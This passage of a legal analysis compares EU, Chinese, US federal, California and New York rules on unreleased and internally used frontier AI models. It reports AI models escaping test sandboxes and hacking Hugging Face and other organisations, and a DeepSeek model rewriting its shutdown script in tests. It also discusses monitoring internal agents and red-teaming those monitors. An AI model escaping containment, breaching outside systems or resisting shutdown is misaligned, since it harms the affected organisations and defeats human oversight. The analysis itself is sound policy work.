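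The limited release makes the case easier, because giving even one partner in the Union access was very probably enough to place the model on the market. If Anthropic had allowed partners to use the model only outside the Union, the earlier questions about internal use would still be open.

Whether Anthropic had to notify may not depend on any of this. It announced the limited release only after testing the model, so it presumably trained the model intending an ordinary release. If so, and if the model was going to exceed the threshold, Anthropic had to notify around the start of training, and a later decision to withhold the model could not remove that obligation.

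The Commission had to negotiate for access. Stan reports that the EU sought it for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules, so neither side had to establish whether Anthropic was legally the model's provider. In a similar dispute now, a company that refused a request for access under Article 92 would risk a fine if it turned out to be a provider.

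### The July incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

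Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, published by Reuters, reported that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of that month. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office sent them requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) explains that one of the topics was security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

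Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

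Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on whether the testing came before the model was placed on the market or put into service, and it has no exception for tests that go wrong. Placing a model on the market requires supplying it, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to want a rule for escapes, but it does not show that the law already contains one.

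The Commission may have better arguments that depend on facts about the model. If the internal-only model came from the same pre-training run as a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, the guidelines would treat the two as one model already on the market, so the test would not have come before placement. OpenAI's staff may also have been using the model for ordinary work as well as research. Either fact would considerably weaken the defense based on Article 2(8). The word "research" in OpenAI's description helps the company a little, but Article 2(6) depends on what OpenAI built the model for and how it used it.

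Andrš concludes that companies can't assume that an unreleased model is outside the AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. The incident involved more than one model, and a company's duty to report is much clearer if any model involved is already on the market than if only the company's own testers have seen them.

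That gap could matter again soon. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Anyone in Europe could read the proofs and build on them, although only OpenAI could use the model.

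Article 2(1)(c) seems to fit this situation. The Act's recitals count content as output, so a mathematician in Paris who relies on one of the proofs is using the system's output in the Union. But the article covers OpenAI at most as the provider or deployer of an AI system. The duties to document the model and manage its systemic risks would still apply only if OpenAI placed the model on the market, and publishing a model's output is not the same as supplying the model.

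Integrating the model into a system does not clearly close the gap either. Recital 97 would apply only if OpenAI had put the system into service, which Article 3(11) defines as own use "in the Union". If American staff ran the system on American servers, only the manuscripts reached Europe. It is unclear how a court would interpret "in the Union", but if the phrase covered every place where somebody downloads a result, Article 2(1)(c) would be largely redundant.

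A better argument rests on the Commission's position on internal processes. The model was plainly essential to producing the manuscripts, so its use was not purely internal if the manuscripts count as a product or service for third parties. It would not matter that OpenAI gave them away. However, it is doubtful whether publishing research is a commercial activity. A court might see the manuscripts as advertising for OpenAI's paid products or as ordinary scientific publication.

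OpenAI could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts research models and their output. Proving theorems is scientific research by almost any definition, so the exemption fits well if OpenAI built the model only for that purpose. But if OpenAI gave mathematics problems to a general-purpose model that it also used for other work, the exemption does not cover the model, even if the manuscripts are scientific.

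## Rules that begin only when a model is offered to others: China's measures and a US Senate bill

China's main regulation on generative AI does not apply to a model that only its developer uses, and it is much clearer on this point than the EU AI Act. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 is harder to classify. It would require developers to take part in government testing from the time they prepare a training run, but its ban on deployment, which would be the easiest part to enforce, would apply only when a developer makes a model available to others.

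### Who China's Interim Measures cover

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) regulate services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other departments. The measures set no compute threshold, so they cover a small chatbot as well as a frontier model.

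Article 2 of the Measures excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI but have not offered it to the mainland public. Because the exclusion covers use as well as development, it avoids the question of where testing ends and everyday work begins, which is hard to settle under the EU Act. A company could use its most capable model to write all its software for years without having any obligations under the Measures.

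The drafters added this exclusion after public comments on an April 2023 draft, according to the law firm Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023). The firm expected the exclusion to greatly reduce the compliance burden on companies developing models and to reassure businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently.

The Measures do not define "public." Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a service and includes organizations among users, so a company that sells access to any business that signs up is clearly covered. It is less clear whether the Measures cover access for a few hand-picked partners, who are not "the public" in the ordinary sense. If a regulator agreed that they are not, a Chinese laboratory could make a limited release like Claude Mythos Preview's without triggering the Measures, but in the EU, supplying a model to a single partner very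 probably places it on the market.

The Measures also do not seem to apply to offering a service only to people abroad, or to publishing a model's work without giving anyone access to the model, as OpenAI did with its mathematics manuscripts. The Measures define users as people or organizations that use a service to generate content, and reading a finished proof does not generate content.

### What a public launch requires

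Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could influence what people think or get them to act together. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) calls these the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products.

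The wording suggests that the drafters were worried mainly about what the public would read. The first rule for providers, in Article 4, prohibits content such as incitement to subversion or separatism, which a model can't spread to the public until the public can use it. Launch is therefore a sensible trigger for rules about content, but a poor one for rules about the theft or escape of a model, which can happen before launch.

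The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) describes two procedures, both starting with the provider's local internet regulator. Generative AI services complete a filing with the national regulator. An app or feature that directly calls a model already on file, through an API or otherwise, only has to register locally. Once an app is online, it must display the model's name and the filing or launch number, either prominently or on its product page.

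By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or features had registered locally. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so local registrations more than doubled in ten months. September and October added 133 filings and 224 registrations. The new filings included three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion or personality. These figures count services, so they don't show how many models Chinese companies have trained but not offered to others.

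Some of the duties concern training. Under Article 7, a provider must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. It must also take steps to improve the quality of its training data. If people label the data by hand, Article 8 requires the provider to give them clear rules and spot-check their work. These duties apply only to companies that offer a service, but they affect earlier training because a company can't comply at launch if it trained the model on unlawful data. The EU's copyright policy requirement has the same effect.

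During an inspection, the provider must explain the source, size and types of its training data, how people labeled it, and how the algorithm works. A national standard adds more detailed practices, such as procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Georgetown University's research center CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the intense competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

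Article 21 leaves most penalties to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law (since amended), the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly or order corrections. If the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

Regulators can suspend public AI services and app stores can remove their listings, but a withheld model has no public service or listing. In July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration reported dealing with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first stage of an enforcement campaign. Han Kun reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, because they lacked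 the licenses required under earlier rules.

### Publishing weights without running a service

The Measures do not mention model weights. A company that uploads its weights and runs no service arguably isn't a provider, because it doesn't generate content for users. Those who download the model run it on their own machines. If a company downloads the model and uses it to offer a chatbot to the mainland public, the downloading company becomes the provider and must go through the launch procedure.

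A regulator could argue the opposite, since Article 22 covers services offered through programming interfaces "and other means", but reading that phrase to include a plain file download seems a stretch. If the narrower reading is right, the Measures are more lenient toward downloadable models, the one kind of release a developer can't undo, than toward a chatbot it could switch off the same day.

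Chinese policy on open weights was still unsettled in 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for encouraging open source, but also for security and controllability. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Also in July, Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

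In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. According to Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), letting people abroad use a model through a website, app or programming interface would not count as an export, but transferring the technology or running it on servers overseas could. The account also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use.

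The proposed export controls would therefore have nearly the opposite trigger to the Interim Measures. The Measures impose duties on a company that offers a chatbot to the mainland public, but probably not on one that only publishes weights. The export controls would apply when a company hands over the weights, but not when foreigners use its chatbot.

DeepSeek makes a similar distinction in its own rules. On December 3, 2026, it published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). To decide whether to release the weights, the company will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports that the policy restricts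 releasing weights under some conditions.

Some evidence supports treating the two separately. About a week earlier, the safety organization Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards, and in 12% with them. People who download the weights can run the model without those safeguards. But the approvals are internal, and DeepSeek can change its policy at any time.

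### The US Senate bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing these systems, partly under classified conditions. Testers would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators, help an adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. They would have to attack the system's safeguards at least as skillfully as real attackers would. Each participating developer would receive a report on the risks found.

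Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, possibly including licensing, and update it every year. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have to develop options for controlling it, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over any materials required for it, which could include code, training data, model weights and details of the training. A company would count as a developer if it designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The definition includes taking steps to start a training run, so a company could have these obligations before its model exists.

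The bill would bar developers that were not meeting these duties from deploying their systems. It defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it as open source. Giving one partner access would count, as would publishing the weights without offering a service, but use by the developer's own staff would not.

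The fine for breaking either the participation duty or the deployment ban would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The bill does not require a system to pass the tests, so one that did badly could still be released as long as the developer had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. The bill also does not specify whether the developer would have to wait for the tests to finish before releasing the system.

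Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the duty to provide information, combined with the penalty, means the bill would regulate developers in practice, even though it gives the department no formal power to do so. That seems right, since few companies would refuse a request if refusing could cost them $1 million a day. The *Review* also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which makes 90 days look very short for setting up classified tests of the most advanced AI systems.

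The bill has not advanced since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A year later, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act on AI before the November elections and that President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that separate bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill had also stalled by late September. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

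### Whether the bill could reach a developer that never releases

Kwon and Casper argue that the bill has no way to enforce its rules on systems that never leave the developer's custody. The deployment ban can't apply to these systems, and although the government could request their weights and code, it would first have to know which company to ask. The bill does not require anyone to announce a training run or register as a developer. A company could therefore ignore the program for years, and the government might find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the model.

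They are right about detection but go too far in claiming there is no enforcement, because the daily fine also applies to breaches of the participation duty. If a company hid a covered system for a year before the department discovered it, the minimum fine would be $365 million, even if the company had released nothing.

Detection may also be easier than they suggest. Few companies can afford such a large training run, so the department could write to all of them and ask which models they have. It would still depend on honest answers, but a company would risk more by lying than by staying silent.

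The company would probably have a better defense in the phrase "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think automating research inside a company would arguably count as such use, but a court might disagree if the company sold nothing based on the model. The bill takes its definition of this commerce from federal firearms law, which does little to clarify how the phrase applies to software that a company runs for itself.

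### What neither covers, and which Chinese laws still apply

The table compares the two, assuming the model exceeds the bill's compute threshold and was built for use in interstate or foreign commerce. For the Chinese rules, "public" means the public in mainland China.

| Situation | China's Interim Measures | Senate bill: duty to take part | Senate bill: deployment ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, tested and stored | No | Yes | No |
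| Used only by the developer's staff | No | Yes | No |
| Available to a few selected partners | Unclear, probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Weights published, no service | Unclear, probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Public app or programming interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither the Measures nor the Senate bill would require the developer of a withheld model to protect its weights against theft, assess the model's dangers itself before staff start using it, or report an incident during testing. SB 1047 would have required all three. Under the Senate bill, government testers might discover a danger, but the developer could keep using the model internally regardless. The Measures' inspection power covers only services, so Chinese inspectors could not use it to ask about the model.

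The exclusion in Article 2 applies only to the Interim Measures, so a Chinese company that withholds a model must still follow the country's other laws. Training on people's private messages, for instance, is handling personal information, so the Personal Information Protection Law can apply even if the company never launches a product. The Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law can also apply to its data and computer networks. These laws protect the data and systems a company works with, rather than requiring it to find out whether its model could help somebody build a weapon.

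Under the proposed export controls, a company might need approval to move an unreleased model to a data center it rents abroad, even if only its own employees used the model there. Keeping the model on a server in China would not trigger the controls.

A broader Chinese law may eventually fill some of these gaps. Merits & Tree's July 2026 bulletin reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency, wants faster work on a general AI law. It also reports that interim measures on human-like AI services took effect that month. As their name indicates, these measures also concern services.

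## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: covered by training, with separate duties for internal use and release

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to a company once it starts a large enough training run, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model. Unlike China's Interim Measures, it also imposes light duties specifically for internal use. The company must write down how it manages the risks, follow what it wrote, and send the state confidential summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies most of SB 53's text but adds registration and faster incident reports.

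### Who becomes a frontier developer

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained or "initiated the training" of one. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the definition counts the computing power a developer "intends to use" as well as what it has already used. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, when it has used almost none of that computing power. Before that day it has no duties under SB 53, however firm its plans, but the EU's two-week notice period may already have started.

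The computing power total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so post-training can take a model over the threshold. A startup that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, that much computing power.

The definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" do not quite match. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model a third of the way through its training run arguably isn't one yet, even though its developer is already a frontier developer. The unfinished model probably does count, since otherwise nobody could have "initiated the training" of a frontier model. But the duty to report incidents applies to frontier models, so a company whose unfinished model caused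 an incident could argue that it had no duty to report it.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework or report on internal use, and SB 53 sets fines only for them. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would still have to report incidents involving a withheld model, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to report them.

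Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
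- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it, so the definition also applies to a model that never leaves the company.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Trigger | Owed for a withheld model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Being a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Discovering an incident | Yes |
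| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Being a frontier developer | Yes |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Deployment | No |
| Risk summaries in that report | Large developers | Deployment | No |
| Review of risks and safeguards | Large developers | Decision to deploy or to use extensively internally | Only if staff use it extensively |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Large developers | Every three months, or another schedule | Yes, if staff use it |

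### Duties that apply all the time

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework that covers all its frontier models, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it responds to incidents, and who inside the company ensures all this happens. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

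The statute sets no grace period, so a company with enough revenue needs its framework as soon as it starts its first run above the threshold. However, Delaney and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for what the framework must promise. A company can choose lax thresholds and fully comply with them, but it risks a fine if it promises a lot and falls short, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less.

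AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach, arguing that prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology and that mandated transparency holds developers to their own commitments. This is a reasonable argument for starting with transparency, but it is weaker for a withheld model, because customers and outside researchers cannot check the company's account against the model itself.

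All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to the weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
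- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior.

For a withheld model, the most surprising omission from this list is theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. SB 1047 would generally have covered such a theft, and the EU's Code of Practice does cover it.

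The whistleblower rules prohibit a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who notices something alarming while using a withheld model may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

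That limit matters most for internal use. If nobody outside the company has access to a model, the employees who use it may be the only people who can contradict what the company tells the state. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can enforce that ban only if somebody discovers that a statement is false or misleading.

### What counts as deployment

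SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. It requires no payment or minimum number of users, so giving a single company access counts as deployment.

This makes most limited releases easier to classify than they are under EU law. Anthropic gave partners Claude Mythos Preview to find security holes in software, and evaluating the model was at most a side benefit. If the model was above the compute threshold, Anthropic deployed it when partners received it in April 2026, not when its own staff began using it in February. When OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October, it did not deploy the model that wrote them, because third parties received the proofs but not the model.

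The harder case is a preview in which customers try an unfinished model and send feedback. The company would call this evaluation, though customers might be using the model for ordinary work. "Primary purpose" is a looser test than SB 1047's "exclusively", so a company has some room to describe a fairly wide preview as testing. SB 53 also doesn't define "third party", so it is unclear whether a laboratory deploys a model by sharing it with a sister company.

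A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

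The company has to publish the report even if only one partner gets the model, so it can't easily keep a limited release secret. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, so a company that supplied a model only to a federal agency, under a contract requiring secrecy, might not have to publish anything.

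### What a company owes for internal use

A large developer's framework must address internal use in two places. Under section 22757.12(a)(10), it must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Under (a)(4), it must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Under (a)(7), the framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, even if staff never use the model.

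Section 22757.12(d) requires the company to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates in writing. The duty to carry out an assessment comes from the company's framework, not from this subsection, so if the framework promises a full assessment once a year, the state may receive little information in the other three quarters.

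The state keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but that report doesn't have to cover internal use. The statute gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, test the model or tell the company to stop using it. A company could report a serious danger in its summary, keep using the model and still comply, as long as it followed its own framework.

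### How much use is "extensive"

Kwon and Casper rightly complain that neither state law defines "extensively," but the word appears only in the provision on reviews before internal use. The general duty to assess and manage internal risk and the duty to send summaries cover any internal use, so a company can't avoid those duties by arguing that only a few employees use the model.

The company can avoid or postpone the review. "Extensively" could refer to the number of employees using the model, the computing power they use, the length of time, or how much the model may do without supervision. These measures can conflict. A thousand employees who ask a model to polish their emails are using it extensively by headcount, but three researchers who let it rewrite training code overnight are probably taking a bigger risk.

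The reference to a "decision" adds to the problem because internal use often grows without one. A model can spread from ten testers to a whole engineering department over two months, and a manager could sincerely say that nobody decided on extensive use. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use fits the provision well, but Anthropic had chosen a clear moment for it.

The simplest solution is for each company to define the word in its framework, for example by requiring a review before more than 50 people use a model or before it can change code unsupervised. SB 53 would then hold the company to its own definition. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest a better dividing line than headcount, based on whether a model is used for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating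 training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Under that approach, the three researchers would need a review and the thousand email writers might not.

### What California dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 omits several of SB 1047's main duties. Developers do not have to be able to shut a model down, write a protocol for it before training starts, or hire an independent auditor every year, and they have no general duty to take reasonable care. SB 53 also omits the ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the tech industry lobbied to weaken the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions during the legislative process.

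SB 53 replaces SB 1047's protocol, which had to be specific enough to satisfy a standard that the company didn't set, with a framework that must address listed subjects but lets the company decide what is good enough. SB 53 keeps outside assessment only as one of those subjects, so a company must describe its approach to using third parties but doesn't have to give them any particular access. Illinois restores audits in its own law, SB 315.

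SB 53 also carries lower fines. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, compared with about $10 million under SB 1047 for a first violation involving a model just above that bill's cost threshold. But SB 53 does not require the violation to have caused harm or an imminent threat, so the state can seek a fine over a missing document.

### How New York's law differs

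*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the legislature passed the act in June 2025 and that Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, after negotiating a rewrite that she signed the following March. The first version prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, replaced that text with one modeled on SB 53, without the ban.

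Judging only by the dates, the ban may have been in force for about a week. The first text was due to take effect around March 19, 90 days after it became law, and Hochul signed the amendment postponing that date on March 27.

The amendment also changed who counts as a large developer, replacing the first version's computing-power test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A lab with no revenue and a very large model it has not released may therefore no longer be subject to the heavier duties, though the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 could cover it again.

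| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Registration | None | Large developers, renewed at least every two years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or one the developer chooses | Quarterly, or one the regulator agrees to |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
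| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act |
| General power to make rules | No | Yes |
| First annual state report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

Registration is the clearest addition. From January, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, and must pay their share of the costs of the regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Because development and operation count, a company must register even if it only trains a model in New York or lets employees there use it.

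The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but not its models. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so the public can see that a company is a large frontier developer, but not that it has an unreleased model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

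New York gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the company determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The four kinds of incident are the same as California's, but the deadline is shorter. The fines match California's for a first violation and can be three times as high for later ones. Morrison Foerster notes that the act's first version would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

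New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and SB 53 has no equivalent clause. If a company trains a model in Texas and only its staff in California use it, the RAISE Act does not apply. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York for academic research.

The most important difference may be the rulemaking power. New York's office can adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could presumably define "extensively" or ask for more detail about internal use. It can also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about which federal reporting standards may substitute for the state's, and another department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

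### What the internal-use duties have produced

The public has seen very little so far because the summaries are confidential and California's first annual reports, on incidents and on whistleblower complaints, are not due until 2027. Most public discussion is about what the summaries should contain.

Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 does not specify what information companies should disclose about internal use. They propose disclosures in four categories: what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and how the company governs their use. If a company will answer only four questions, they would start with these:

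- What worrying behavior does it monitor for, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

They want an update every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, with a short public version and a fuller confidential one.

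Delaney and colleagues go further and ask for a safety case, a structured argument that internal use is acceptably safe. The company would assess whether a misbehaving model and a malicious employee each have the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. The evidence might include the share of real engineering tasks the model can complete, or how it behaves in a test where nobody appears to be watching. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model is unable to cause harm to weaken fastest, because models keep improving.

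Their trigger is also more useful than a fixed reporting schedule. An internal system needs a report if it is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes its goals harder to check. If a change seriously undermines the previous safety case, the company has 14 days to write a new one. Quarterly reports cover gradual changes that no single decision would reveal. This would solve much of the problem with "extensively" but goes well beyond what either statute requires.

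Both proposals depend on the company's honesty. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but they think it has little incentive to mislead because the written record could later be used against it. That seems optimistic about reports the public never sees. A company may also avoid looking hard for problems it would have to disclose, a worry they attribute to METR. SB 53's wording makes this worse because a company that does fewer assessments has less to summarize.

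Voluntary checks have gone further than the legal ones. According to Charnock and colleagues, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest internal models so it could assess the risks of internal use across several companies for the first time. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities that a regulator could not have discovered from a quarterly summary.

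Some companies' published frameworks address internal use. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's concern about models sabotaging the company's work, Google DeepMind's safeguards for high-stakes internal deployments, and OpenAI's statement that safeguards must withstand malicious insiders as well as misaligned models. Under SB 53, California can enforce such statements as commitments, at least where they form part of a company's official framework.

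### The Hugging Face hack and the first enforcement disputes

When OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident did not trigger any duty to report under SB 53. The state said that it fell below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nothing suggests that anybody was injured or that the damage came near the $1 billion specified in the law's definitions. OpenAI would otherwise have had to report only if its models had deceived it in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

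Pho reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Wiener has a point about this incident, because SB 1047's reporting duty would have covered a model acting on its own during a test if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation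 from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also links the request to the hack.

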